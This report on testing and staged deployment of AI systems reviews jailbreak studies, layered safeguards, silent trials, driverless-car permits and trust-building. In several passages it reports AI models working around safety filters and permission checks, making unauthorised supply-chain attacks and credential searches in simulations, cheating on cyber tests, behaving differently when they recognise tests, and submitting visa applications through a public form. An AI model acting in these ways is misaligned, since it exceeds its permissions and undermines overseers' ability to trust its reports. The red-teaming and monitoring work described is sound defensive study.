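They compiled 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five risks: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. They then tried 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak techniques, and 500 more chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They tested the combinations that did well on small samples against all 360 requests. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests for at least one risk.

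| Model | Universal, out of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, out of 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models, so a criminal who fails with one model could try another. Newer versions were not always safer. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal in biology against Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four fields.

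FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard that requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack of the listed kinds reliably yields usable help with any of the five risks. Timm and colleagues deliberately set a low standard, which developers can meet with defences that other companies have already publicly described and used. They recommend several layers, including filters on requests and answers, monitors that track the model's reasoning and internal signals, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's rules.

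Failing such a standard is strong evidence of neglect, because the remedy already exists. Passing it is much weaker evidence of good safeguards, because the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. The standard is also based on common industry practice, so it would be low if every company had poor safeguards.

Some of the counts are probably too low. An automated checker classified each answer as harmful or harmless, and Timm and colleagues compared its results with human judgments on 600 answers. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers but missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. If it missed jailbreaks at the same rate for every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. In biology the checker missed 33%, so an attack that worked every time would score about 67%.

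The checker's misses can't have been quite that even, since it found ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3. Still, the zero for Grok 4.5 in biology deserves caution. Timm and colleagues argue that the misses don't change the models' ranking, which is plausible because the gaps between the models are wide.

The clean results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that common attacks seldom work on them. But by the 3/n rule for tests without a failure, up to 0.3% of combinations could still work after 1,000 clean results. The techniques in the study can combine in over 100 million ways, so roughly 300,000 successful combinations could remain.

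### What expert attackers found

UK AISI's red team has the time and skill to keep changing its approach. It had found some way to bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, according to the UK government's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. However, Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

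Davies, who leads the red team, also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). The gains came from engineering work on safeguards, so a buyer can't assume the most capable model is the best protected.

In spring 2026 the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. It produced prohibited content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. It also reported that companies try to fix such faults and report back.

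FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 some weeks later and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in the meantime. A fixed list of attacks is also easier to withstand than experts who change their approach when an attack fails, so a buyer should give more weight to the earlier failure than to the later pass.

The six hours of expert work needed to find a universal jailbreak provide limited protection, because whoever finds one can share it. Everyone else can then use it in minutes until the provider blocks it.

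OpenAI has since strengthened the model itself. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, including filters outside the model, have to block the remaining 8.5%.

### Layers and repeated attempts

How much a second layer helps depends on whether it fails on the same inputs as the first. Suppose two filters each stop 90% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first lets 100 through. If the second fails independently, it stops 90 of those and lets through 10, or 1% of the total. If it fails on exactly the same inputs, it stops none of them, and 10% of all attacks succeed. In general:

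share that gets past both = share that gets past the first × share of those that also gets past the second

For Astra, adding a filter that stops 90% of attacks would reduce the 8.5% attack success rate to 0.85% if the filter's failures were independent, but might not reduce it at all if the filter missed the same attacks. Two filters are likely to miss the same attacks if they were trained on the same examples, or if both read only text and the attack is in a picture. Multiplying the separate failure rates can therefore make the system look safer than it is, so testers need to attack the whole system and measure how many attacks succeed.

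Anthropic uses two layers of defense against prompt injection in its coding agent. One inspects material before the agent acts on it, and the other inspects the agent's actions before they take effect. Because the layers check different things, they are less likely to miss the same attack, although their failures may still be correlated.

To prevent harmful hacking, Anthropic runs a quick check on all traffic, then sends anything related to cybersecurity to a second, more careful model. A request that the first check misses never reaches the second model, so the second is not a backup for the first. If each stage caught 90% of the attacks it received, the pair would stop only 81%, fewer than either would alone. This arrangement saves computing and avoids false alarms, but the first check has to be very sensitive. To make that easier, Anthropic uses the first check only to identify the subject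 and the second model to judge whether the request is harmful.

An attack that rarely works is still likely to succeed at least once if it is tried often enough. If it works with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance of working on each try, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If 1,000 applicants copied a trick like that from the internet, at least one would probably gain from it.

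Published results sometimes fit this formula well. The security firm Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with prompt injections from public competitions, and five of 7,124 attempts (0.07%) succeeded. From that rate, the formula predicts a success rate of 0.7% over ten tries and about 1% over 15, which matches Anthropic's reported figures. For other companies' models, the rate over 15 tries ranged from 9.2% to 53%.

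However, the attacks in that test came from competitions against earlier models. Anthropic notes that models usually do worse against attacks designed for them, and it left the targeted models out of the comparison to keep it fair. Once a new model is popular enough for attackers to study, they can design attacks for it, so its rate in real use could be well above 0.07%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and it can be badly wrong when they aren't. VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 in a test of computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. The formula would have predicted about 86% after only ten. Some attacks, or attacks on some tasks, evidently kept failing however often the testers tried. Safeguards lowered the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%, which is still very high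 for an agent that can act on someone's behalf.

A provider can also limit the number of attempts. If it closes an account after 20 failed attacks, an attack that works once in 1,000 tries has about a 2% chance of succeeding before the account is closed. The attacker can open more accounts, so the provider also needs a way to recognise the same person across accounts.

### How well the tests predict real use

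A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the internal signals of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use, though this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

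Concealing a test from a capable agent is hard. AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed environment and took precautions to hide the agent's location from it. OpenClaw still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In several of the 2026 test incidents, however, models mistook real systems for part of an exercise.

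More realistic tests are one response, but two of them gave conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 tasks, monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra, about one in 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they flagged Astra more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. In September 2026, AISI found that Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

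Both results can be right, because a model can improve on average and still become worse in a particular situation. OpenAI averaged over many tasks, while the institute looked at one kind of dangerous behaviour. The institute's result is more relevant to someone choosing an agent to maintain public software, because its test is closer to the work the agent would do.

Tests can also overstate or understate a model's abilities. According to Digital Watch, the practice networks on which UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 had no active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms, so success there may exaggerate the danger to a well-run company. Limiting computing power can make a model seem less capable than it is, because AISI found that agents solve harder tasks when allowed more computing power. AISI also found cheating in all its tests of cyber abilities. An agent that finds a shortcut to the answer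 may get credit for a skill it doesn't have.

Developers also monitor how their own staff use a model before release, to catch problems nobody thought to test for. Anthropic used this method to find rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a task. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, too few for most tests to reveal.

#### Changes after release

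A test result can also go out of date when the provider changes the system. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), a jailbreak then prompted US export controls, and by 1 July the model was back with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. If as many as 1% of attempts still worked, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

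FAR.AI ran its tests in the week of 13 July. On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had reduced false alarms by blocking about 85% fewer biology requests, while still barring riskier work such as virology. FAR.AI's clean result for biology therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, though the change may not have made the model easier to misuse. A provider should repeat the relevant tests whenever it loosens a safeguard, as it would after changing the model.

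Monitoring after release can catch some of what the tests missed. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and reviewed recent use of the model. According to SecurityWeek, the company concluded that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only public information, and it found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous material. Such a review is not conclusive, since a jailbreak that evades the filters may also evade the monitors.

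Monitoring also works best when a provider can still undo the harm. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can close an account or add a filter within hours, but no provider can take back instructions someone has already copied or repair a model file that thousands of people have downloaded.

A safety margin is more useful against mistakes of that kind, because it works before anyone knows exactly where the danger is. Anthropic made Fable 5's safeguards deliberately cautious, and they took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because that model was better at hacking.

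Most users affected by the safeguards are innocent. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious (an invented figure) and the safeguards take effect in 500 of those 10,000 sessions. Even if they catch the malicious one, the other 499 are false alarms. With Fable, the older model usually answers instead, so a false alarm may mean only a weaker answer, but it is a real obstacle for a biologist whose work the older model can't do.

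The ranking tool's maker can set its filter for hidden instructions to flag even mildly suspicious CVs, provided that the tool sends them to a recruiter instead of rejecting them. If the filter wrongly flags 5% of honest CVs, an employer with 300 applicants has about 15 extra applications to read, which takes an hour and a quarter at five minutes each.

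## How is a system tried on real people in steps?

Tests before release can't show how recruiters will react to a score or what applicants will upload. To find out, the provider has to try the tool on real people. The provider can limit harm by starting with few people and giving the tool little influence over them.

### Forms of trial, from least to most exposure

| Form of trial | Who can come to harm | What the organisers learn | What they need first |
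|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the tool scores live applications, but nobody who decides on them sees the scores | Applicants, if their data leaks | How accurate the tool is on current applications, and which files it can't read | Secure storage, and a log of every file, score and model version |
| Advice: a recruiter sees each score and makes the decision | Applicants whose scores are wrong, if the recruiter goes along with them | How recruiters use the scores | Recruiters with the time and authority to overrule the tool |
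| Pilot in one place: one employer works from the ranking | Everyone who applies there | Whether the whole process works, including in busy weeks | A stop rule, a way back to the old process, and a way for applicants to complain and be compensated |
| Selected users: a few chosen employers get access | Applicants to all of them | Problems that a single employer would not have met | Contracts that limit use, and a separate off switch for each customer |
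| Gradual widening: the number of employers grows in steps | A growing share of the public | Rarer faults | Automatic monitoring, and a waiting period between steps |

Each form also needs the safeguards in the rows above it. The order is approximate, because a pilot at a supermarket chain with 50,000 applicants exposes more people than a release to ten small firms.

Recruiters don't see the scores during silent running, also known as shadow mode, so it is the only one of these forms in which a wrong score can't lose anyone an interview. It also can't show how the scores would affect recruiters. Testers need a right answer to compare the scores with, and they don't always have one. If the tool gives a high score to someone the recruiters reject, nobody finds out whether that person would have been good at the job.

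Recruiters who see a score may accept it against their own judgment, a tendency known as automation bias. The employer can measure this by having recruiters write down their decision before they see the score and again afterwards. If they almost never disagree with the tool, either the tool is very good or they aren't checking it carefully. To find out which, the employer could add invented applications with deliberately wrong scores and count how many the recruiters catch.

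In a pilot, the employer must be able to return to its old process, which it can't do if it has already dismissed half its recruiters. Restoring an earlier version of the software may take minutes, but it doesn't undo 40 rejection letters sent yesterday. Holding letters for a few days would leave time to correct mistakes.

Employers who volunteer for early access are rarely typical. They are likely to have tidy records and someone who wants the tool to succeed, so the provider should also recruit a few customers with old software and messy files.

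The wait between steps should be long enough for problems to appear. Suppose applicants usually hear back after three weeks and start complaining in the fourth. If the provider doubles the number of employers every week, it will have eight times the original number when the first complaints arrive.

For AI agents, Huo and colleagues recommend keeping logs for at least as long as the rollout lasts and making them searchable by task, date and outcome. They also want a channel for users to report failures, with each report linked to the record of what the agent did. In hiring, applicants must also be able to report failures, even though they don't use the tool themselves. Applicants who missed an interview because of a mistake may value a late interview more than money.

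### How to write a stop rule

A stop rule sets out in advance which results will pause or end a trial. It should also state who counts those results, who can stop the trial and what has to happen before it restarts. The employer's rule for a pilot of the ranking tool might read like this:

- Any recruiter must switch the tool off at once if it discloses an application to the wrong person, contacts an applicant by itself or marks someone down for taking maternity leave.
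- Two recruiters compare the tool's reading of the first 100 applications with the original files. If they find three serious reading errors, such as a missing degree, they switch the tool off and return to the old process.
- The trial also pauses if the log fails or the checks fall more than two days behind, because nobody would then know whether the tool had passed a limit.
- Only the employer's head of recruitment can restart the trial, and only after the repaired tool has passed a test on new files.

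The limit of three is a compromise between stopping a good tool and letting a bad one carry on. Suppose the employer can accept serious reading errors in 1% of applications but not in 5%. The binomial formula gives the chance that each kind of tool reaches the limit within 100 applications:

| Errors that stop the trial | Chance of stopping a tool with a 1% error rate | Chance of stopping a tool with a 5% error rate |
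|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 96% |
| 3 | 8% | 88% |
| 4 | 2% | 74% |

A needless pause does this employer little harm because its recruiters can take over, so it might even choose a limit of two errors. A hospital that would have to cancel operations during a pause might prefer a higher limit for minor errors. Checking more cases makes needless pauses less likely and necessary ones more likely. With 200 applications and a limit of five errors, the chances are 5% and 97%, respectively.

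The employer should set the error limit and define what counts as an error in advance, as with the pass mark for a test. Otherwise, after two errors, anyone who wants the tool to succeed has a reason to argue that the third doesn't count, perhaps because the CV was badly laid out.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a much rarer and more serious error affects one applicant in 2,000. For example, the tool might mix up two people's files and put a strong candidate at the bottom of the list. If errors are independent, the chance of seeing at least one such error among n applicants is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ.

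| Applicants in the trial | Chance of at least one serious error | Average number of people affected |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 14% | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | 78% | 1.5 |
| 6,000 | 95% | 3 |

A pilot with 300 applicants would therefore have an 86% chance of showing no such error, in which case the employer could not distinguish this tool from one that never makes the error. If the tool then scored a million people, the error would harm about 500 of them. A small trial cannot show that rare harm is absent. By the rule for tests without a failure, a clean result from 300 applicants doesn't even rule out an error rate of one in 100.

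If one error occurred among the 300, the employer would know that the fault exists but not how common it is. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be from about one in 12,000 to one in 54.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every error. If reviewers catch only half of them, the chance of finding one among 300 applicants falls to 7%, and the trial needs about 12,000 applicants for a 95% chance. Twenty employers with 300 applicants each could reach 6,000 between them only if they all look for the same errors and share what they find.

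A pilot of 300 is still useful for finding common faults. An error that strikes one applicant in 50 is almost certain to appear.

### Silent trials in medicine

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe how silent running exposed a serious fault in their model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model analyses ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. Its predictions of which kidneys will need surgery could help doctors spare other infants painful tests. On held-out images, it had an AUC of 0.90.

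From August to December 2020, a separate team ran the model on images of 523 kidneys from current patients. The doctors treated these patients as usual, without seeing the predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, because the model classified every kidney as needing surgery.

The new patients were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were processed JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG before giving them to the model raised the AUC to about 0.85.

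Because the researchers had found this fix by experimenting on the trial's data, they needed new patients to confirm it. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which a version that also used the patient's age and the kidney's side had an AUC of 0.91. The clinicians had aimed to catch 90% of the kidneys that needed surgery, and the model caught 97%. But it correctly cleared only 54% of the others, so about four in five of the kidneys it flagged did not need surgery.

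The team also reported that the model caught over 90% of cases in every group they examined, but some groups were very small. Only six of the girls' kidneys needed surgery, and catching all six is consistent with missing up to 39% of such cases in a larger group.

Other hospitals have used silent running in different ways:

- Great Ormond Street Hospital in London stored predictions of how long children would stay, without showing them to clinicians. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* covers 1,052 admissions over six months.
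- In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers in Britain's National Health Service used silent results to choose a system's settings. The results also went into its safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.
- *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for bias checks and stress tests before a system moves beyond silent running. The stress tests include scans badly distorted by metal.

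The quality of these trials varies widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 suitable studies from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was wrong with the patients.

Melissa McCradden, one of the researchers, would like silent trials to become mandatory for medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). The Toronto trial is a good argument for this, since a live launch would have given doctors an alarm for every child. But silent trials have no formal guidelines yet, so a hospital could meet the requirement by reporting an AUC and little else. Much less is known about what happens after the trials. Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt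 and retire models in routine use.

### Permits for driverless cars

California requires driverless vehicles to be tested in steps. Under rules finalized in April 2026, manufacturers must test first with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to offer a commercial service. Each phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that trucks must drive at least 200,000 of their total million miles in California.

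The California DMV's rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, also require a safety case that covers the AI, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. The company must show that it can pay for deaths, injuries and damage, for example through insurance. If it later wants to change the conditions in which its cars operate, it generally has to update the safety case and drive at least 25,000 more test miles.

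These distances are too short to reveal rare dangers. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven. A car that covers 50,000 miles without killing anyone could still have a death rate nearly 5,000 times the national rate. The DMV therefore also asks for data on collisions, hard braking and vehicles that got stuck. Hard braking is much more common than fatal crashes, so it can give an earlier warning. The equivalent in hiring would be a misread CV that a recruiter corrects in time.

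#### The Cruise suspension

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was already running a driverless taxi service in San Francisco when the DMV asked it to halve its fleet in August 2023. Its cars had been in several incidents, including a collision with a fire engine.

On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her and stopped, but then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the suspension moved it back to the earliest stage on public roads.

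The DMV's main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had shown officials a video that ended before the taxi dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. A law firm it hired later found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, but had not told the officials about the dragging.

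The suspension came 22 days after the crash. An authority can only apply a stop rule to events it knows about, so it should have direct access to the records, or the company should at least be required to hand them over promptly. The hiring pilot has the same weakness if the software company keeps the only log.

#### Waymo's freeway restriction

The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict where, how fast, in what weather and with how many cars a company operates. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo, another driverless taxi company, from California's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101. There were no collisions or injuries. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic.

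Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. It plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, and must prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before rides resume. Stepwise exposure should work like this. Waymo went back one step in the conditions where its cars had failed, before anyone was hurt in the construction zone.

The case also shows how much a long trial can miss. Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The construction-zone problem kept recurring despite earlier corrections. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in the state in 2026.

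Some people object to allowing certain vehicles even the first step. CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* reports that the California branch of the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, is challenging the rules that let companies seek permits for driverless heavy trucks.

### Limited releases of frontier models

Developers of the most capable AI models also widen access in steps, though mostly by their own choice. A model may go first to the developer's staff, then to outside testers and vetted organisations, and finally to the public.

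These steps differ from a hiring pilot because many of the people at risk never use the model. If a customer uses it to break into a hospital's computers, patients are affected. The provider therefore has to vet its customers as well as monitor the model.

Anthropic gives only vetted organisations access to Claude Mythos, and has made this a lasting arrangement. It lets people who defend computer networks use more of the model's abilities without making those abilities available to every criminal. It also gives the chosen companies an advantage over equally honest ones that are too small to pass the vetting.

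Using a model inside a company can reveal rare faults, because a popular model produces many outputs. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs. A sample of 300 outputs would have had at most a 3% chance of including such a case.

Staff and vetted customers, however, have little reason to attack a model's filters, so their experience is a poor guide to what happens when anyone can sign up. For example, the jailbreak that led to export controls on Fable 5 came after the model's public release. Loosening a safeguard, as Anthropic later did for biology, also lets existing users do more, so it needs separate monitoring and a way to reverse the change.

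### Whether "pilot" and "beta" excuse poor testing

A company can call a product a "pilot" or "beta" after hardly testing it, and leave the public to find the faults. The label may make customers more forgiving. Some products keep it for years, with no limit on the number of users and no criteria for withdrawing the product. The people affected may have no choice about taking part, such as when they apply for a job with an employer that uses a beta version of the ranking tool.

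The usual argument for trying a system in steps is that any new product has faults that only real use will reveal, so it is better for a few people to meet them than for everyone to do so at once. Suppose a tool that scores applicants makes an error that harms one in 2,000 of them and takes some weeks to come to light. If the tool scores 100,000 people in that time, the error harms about 50. If the provider instead starts with 300 applicants, waits, and then scores another 3,000, the error has an 81% chance of appearing by the end of the second step and harms fewer than two people on average.

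But that comparison assumes that the provider would otherwise have launched the tool to everyone. If the tool would otherwise have spent another month in the laboratory, the pilot exposes 300 people to faults that further tests there might have found. For example, trying the model on a few dozen recent images first would probably have revealed the Toronto team's file-format problem. Small steps also help only if the company is prepared to stop and keeps its safeguards in place, as Uber failed to do before the Tempe crash.

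Releasing a system to people in steps is safer than launching it all at once, but it doesn't replace earlier tests. A serious pilot starts only after the product has passed set tests, and it has a limit on the number of people, an end date and a written rule for when to stop. Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires some of this for high-risk systems, including an approved plan and a time limit, but most products fall outside it. A job applicant who sees "beta" on an employer's website usually can't tell whether any of these protections exist.

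## How is openness supposed to build trust?

A provider could remove the applicant's doubt about a "beta" tool by publishing the tests the tool passed, the trial's end date and the rule for stopping the trial. The simplest argument for openness is that people who can see such evidence will rely on careful providers and avoid careless ones. Trust researchers agree that evidence matters, but several doubt that publishing it is enough.

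### What trust is based on

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control them. They argued that people look for three qualities in someone they might trust. Ability is competence at the task in question. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person giving the trust, apart from any profit. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable.

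Test results are mainly evidence of ability. The ranking tool could pass every test while its maker sold the applicants' data or the employer used the scores to find people who would accept low pay. A program has no goodwill or principles, so applicants have to look for benevolence and integrity in the organisations behind it. A company that publishes results damaging to itself, as Anthropic did in September 2026, gives some evidence of integrity, but this evidence is limited because outsiders can't see what else it could have disclosed.

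Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, applied similar ideas to machines. With too much trust, people rely on the machine where it fails, and with too little they ignore it where it would help. Lee and See distinguished three ways in which trust can fit or fail to fit:

- Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the machine's abilities.
- Resolution is how far trust changes when those abilities change. If a new version of the ranking tool cuts serious errors from 10% to 1% and recruiters rely on it no more than before, their trust has poor resolution.
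- Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right function and the right time. A recruiter's trust is specific if they accept scores for one-column CVs, check two-column CVs by hand, and check everything for a week after an update.

A single accuracy figure can help with calibration, but a recruiter can't develop specific trust without separate results for each layout and version.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that society should aim to trust people and institutions that are trustworthy and distrust those that aren't, which requires evidence of their competence, honesty and reliability. Simply aiming for more trust isn't enough, since trusting a swindler is a mistake. In *A Question of Trust*, her BBC Reith Lectures of 2002, O'Neill also argued that transparency ends secrecy but doesn't necessarily reduce deception, which does more damage than secrecy. People who expect everything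 they write to become public may write less honestly.

O'Neill later served on the working group for the Royal Society's *Science as an Open Enterprise* (2012), which said that openness is useful only if readers can find the information, understand it, judge how reliable it is and use it. A provider that puts 10,000 raw test scores on its website meets only the first of these conditions.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jacovi and colleagues, defines trust more precisely. Trusting an AI system always means expecting it to keep to a particular "contract", which somebody has to state explicitly. A contract here is a promise about behaviour, not necessarily a legal document. "Your CV's layout will not change your score by more than five points" is a promise that people can test, unlike "Our tool is trustworthy". Accuracy is only one possible promise, and each promise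 needs its own evidence, so an accuracy test can't show that the tool keeps personal data private.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that a person may believe a system will keep its contract for reasons unrelated to its trustworthiness. Trust is "warranted" only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If an applicant trusts the ranking tool because the employer has an attractive website, that trust is not warranted, even if the tool is excellent.

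### The chain from test to trust

Openness produces warranted trust only if several things happen in order, and any of them can go wrong:

1. The developer tests the right thing. An honest report can't reveal a fault that nobody looked for. Epic's own tests of its sepsis model used a definition of sepsis that made the model look better than it was.
2. The developer reports truthfully and leaves out nothing important. Cruise's staff did not tell California officials that one of its taxis had dragged a woman along the road.
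3. The report reaches the affected people, or someone acting for them. An applicant in an EU trial can have its registration number and still be unable to read the entry.
4. These readers can understand and check the report. Few applicants know what an AUC of 0.9 means, and those who do would still need access to the tool or its data to check the figure.
5. They can act on what they learn. It is little use discovering that the tool misreads two-column CVs on the day after the vacancy closes.

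Better writing helps only with the fourth step, understanding. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the 300 applicants receive a notice about the tool, a fifth of those read it, half of the readers understand it, and a tenth of those who understand it can act on it. The notice then makes a practical difference to one or two people. Rewriting it so that every reader understood it would raise the number to three.

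A technical report doesn't have to be readable by everyone, provided that a competent person on the applicants' side receives it and has the power to act. If one trade-union lawyer reads the full test report, finds a serious gap and can make the employer pause the trial, all 300 applicants benefit. The applicants then have to decide whether to trust the lawyer, but that is often easier than judging the AI system, because union members can look at their union's record, while few people can assess a model released last month.

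If openness works, it will sometimes reduce trust. Applicants who learn that a tool gives identical CVs different scores should trust it less. How much people trust a company afterwards is therefore the wrong measure of whether its openness succeeded.

### What each method adds

Most of the methods organisations can use to build trust in their AI systems help with only one or two steps in the chain. Some give people information, some let an outsider check that information, and some give people power over what happens to them.

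| Method | Main effect | What it adds for the 300 applicants | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to affected people | Informs | They learn that the tool exists and can ask about it | Whether the tool works |
| Explanation of one decision | Informs | An applicant may spot that the tool missed a degree | Whether the stated reason is the real one |
| System card | Informs | Their representatives can read about tests, risks and safeguards in one place | What the developer chose not to test or publish |
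| Public register | Informs | Journalists and unions can find out which employers use the tool | Whether entries are complete and up to date |
| Incident report | Informs | They learn about failures in real use | Failures that nobody noticed or admitted |
| Outside testing | Verifies | Someone other than the maker checks its claims | Who chose the testers and what they could see |
| Certificate | Verifies | They get a short answer without reading a test report | Anything outside the standard, and later versions |
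| Consent and consultation | Gives power | They can refuse the tool, or influence the trial before it starts | Whether refusing costs them the job |
| Appeal and compensation | Gives power | They can have a mistake corrected or receive payment for it | Harm that they never discover |

Explanations are the most disputed of these. *Trust in AI* (2022) argues that understanding how a model works is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it, and that testing its behaviour from outside is both. Doctors similarly relied on aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. To decide whether to trust a model, a person would collect evidence about its behaviour, estimate the chance that a specific promise about it will hold, and weigh that chance against the consequences of failure. The result would determine how closely people need to supervise the model.

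This is persuasive for an employer, which can run 1,000 CVs through the ranking tool and count the errors, but less so for an applicant, who sees at most one score. An applicant with a degree who reads "We found no university degree" learns that something went wrong, which they couldn't learn from an average over 1,000 other people. In that case, the explanation helps the applicant challenge the tool more than it helps them decide whether to trust it.

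A certificate saves people from having to understand a test, but only if they know who did the checking. The CE mark on a hiring tool will usually be based on the provider's own assessment. An applicant who thinks the mark means a government inspector approved the tool will trust it for a false reason.

Incident reports are valuable because they come from real use, but an authority may learn much more from them than the public does. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) describes one example. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The department had processed none of them. Anthropic's public report the next day confirmed several incidents but did not name the systems affected, and the details about the visas came from a State Department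 official. A White House task force then announced that AI companies must report and remedy such incidents, but it did not specify any penalties for failing to do so.

An applicant who is asked for consent can only accept or refuse a trial as it stands, but people consulted during planning can influence its design. For example, disabled jobseekers can point out that a hiring tool may misjudge long gaps in a CV, and the employer can then change the plan for everybody.

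Compensation also gives a provider a reason to take the earlier steps seriously. If every serious misreading costs the software company €500, it can save money by testing two-column CVs. The promise to pay is evidence that the company expects few errors, because it could hardly afford to make the promise if it expected thousands. O'Neill made a similar point in a 2013 talk with the example of a shop that takes back unwanted socks without asking questions. The shop makes itself vulnerable to its customers, which gives them a good reason to trust it.

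### Safety frameworks that promise little

Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks that explain how they look for catastrophic risks and what they will do about them, so anyone can see how much each company commits to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

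The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 20% | 75% |
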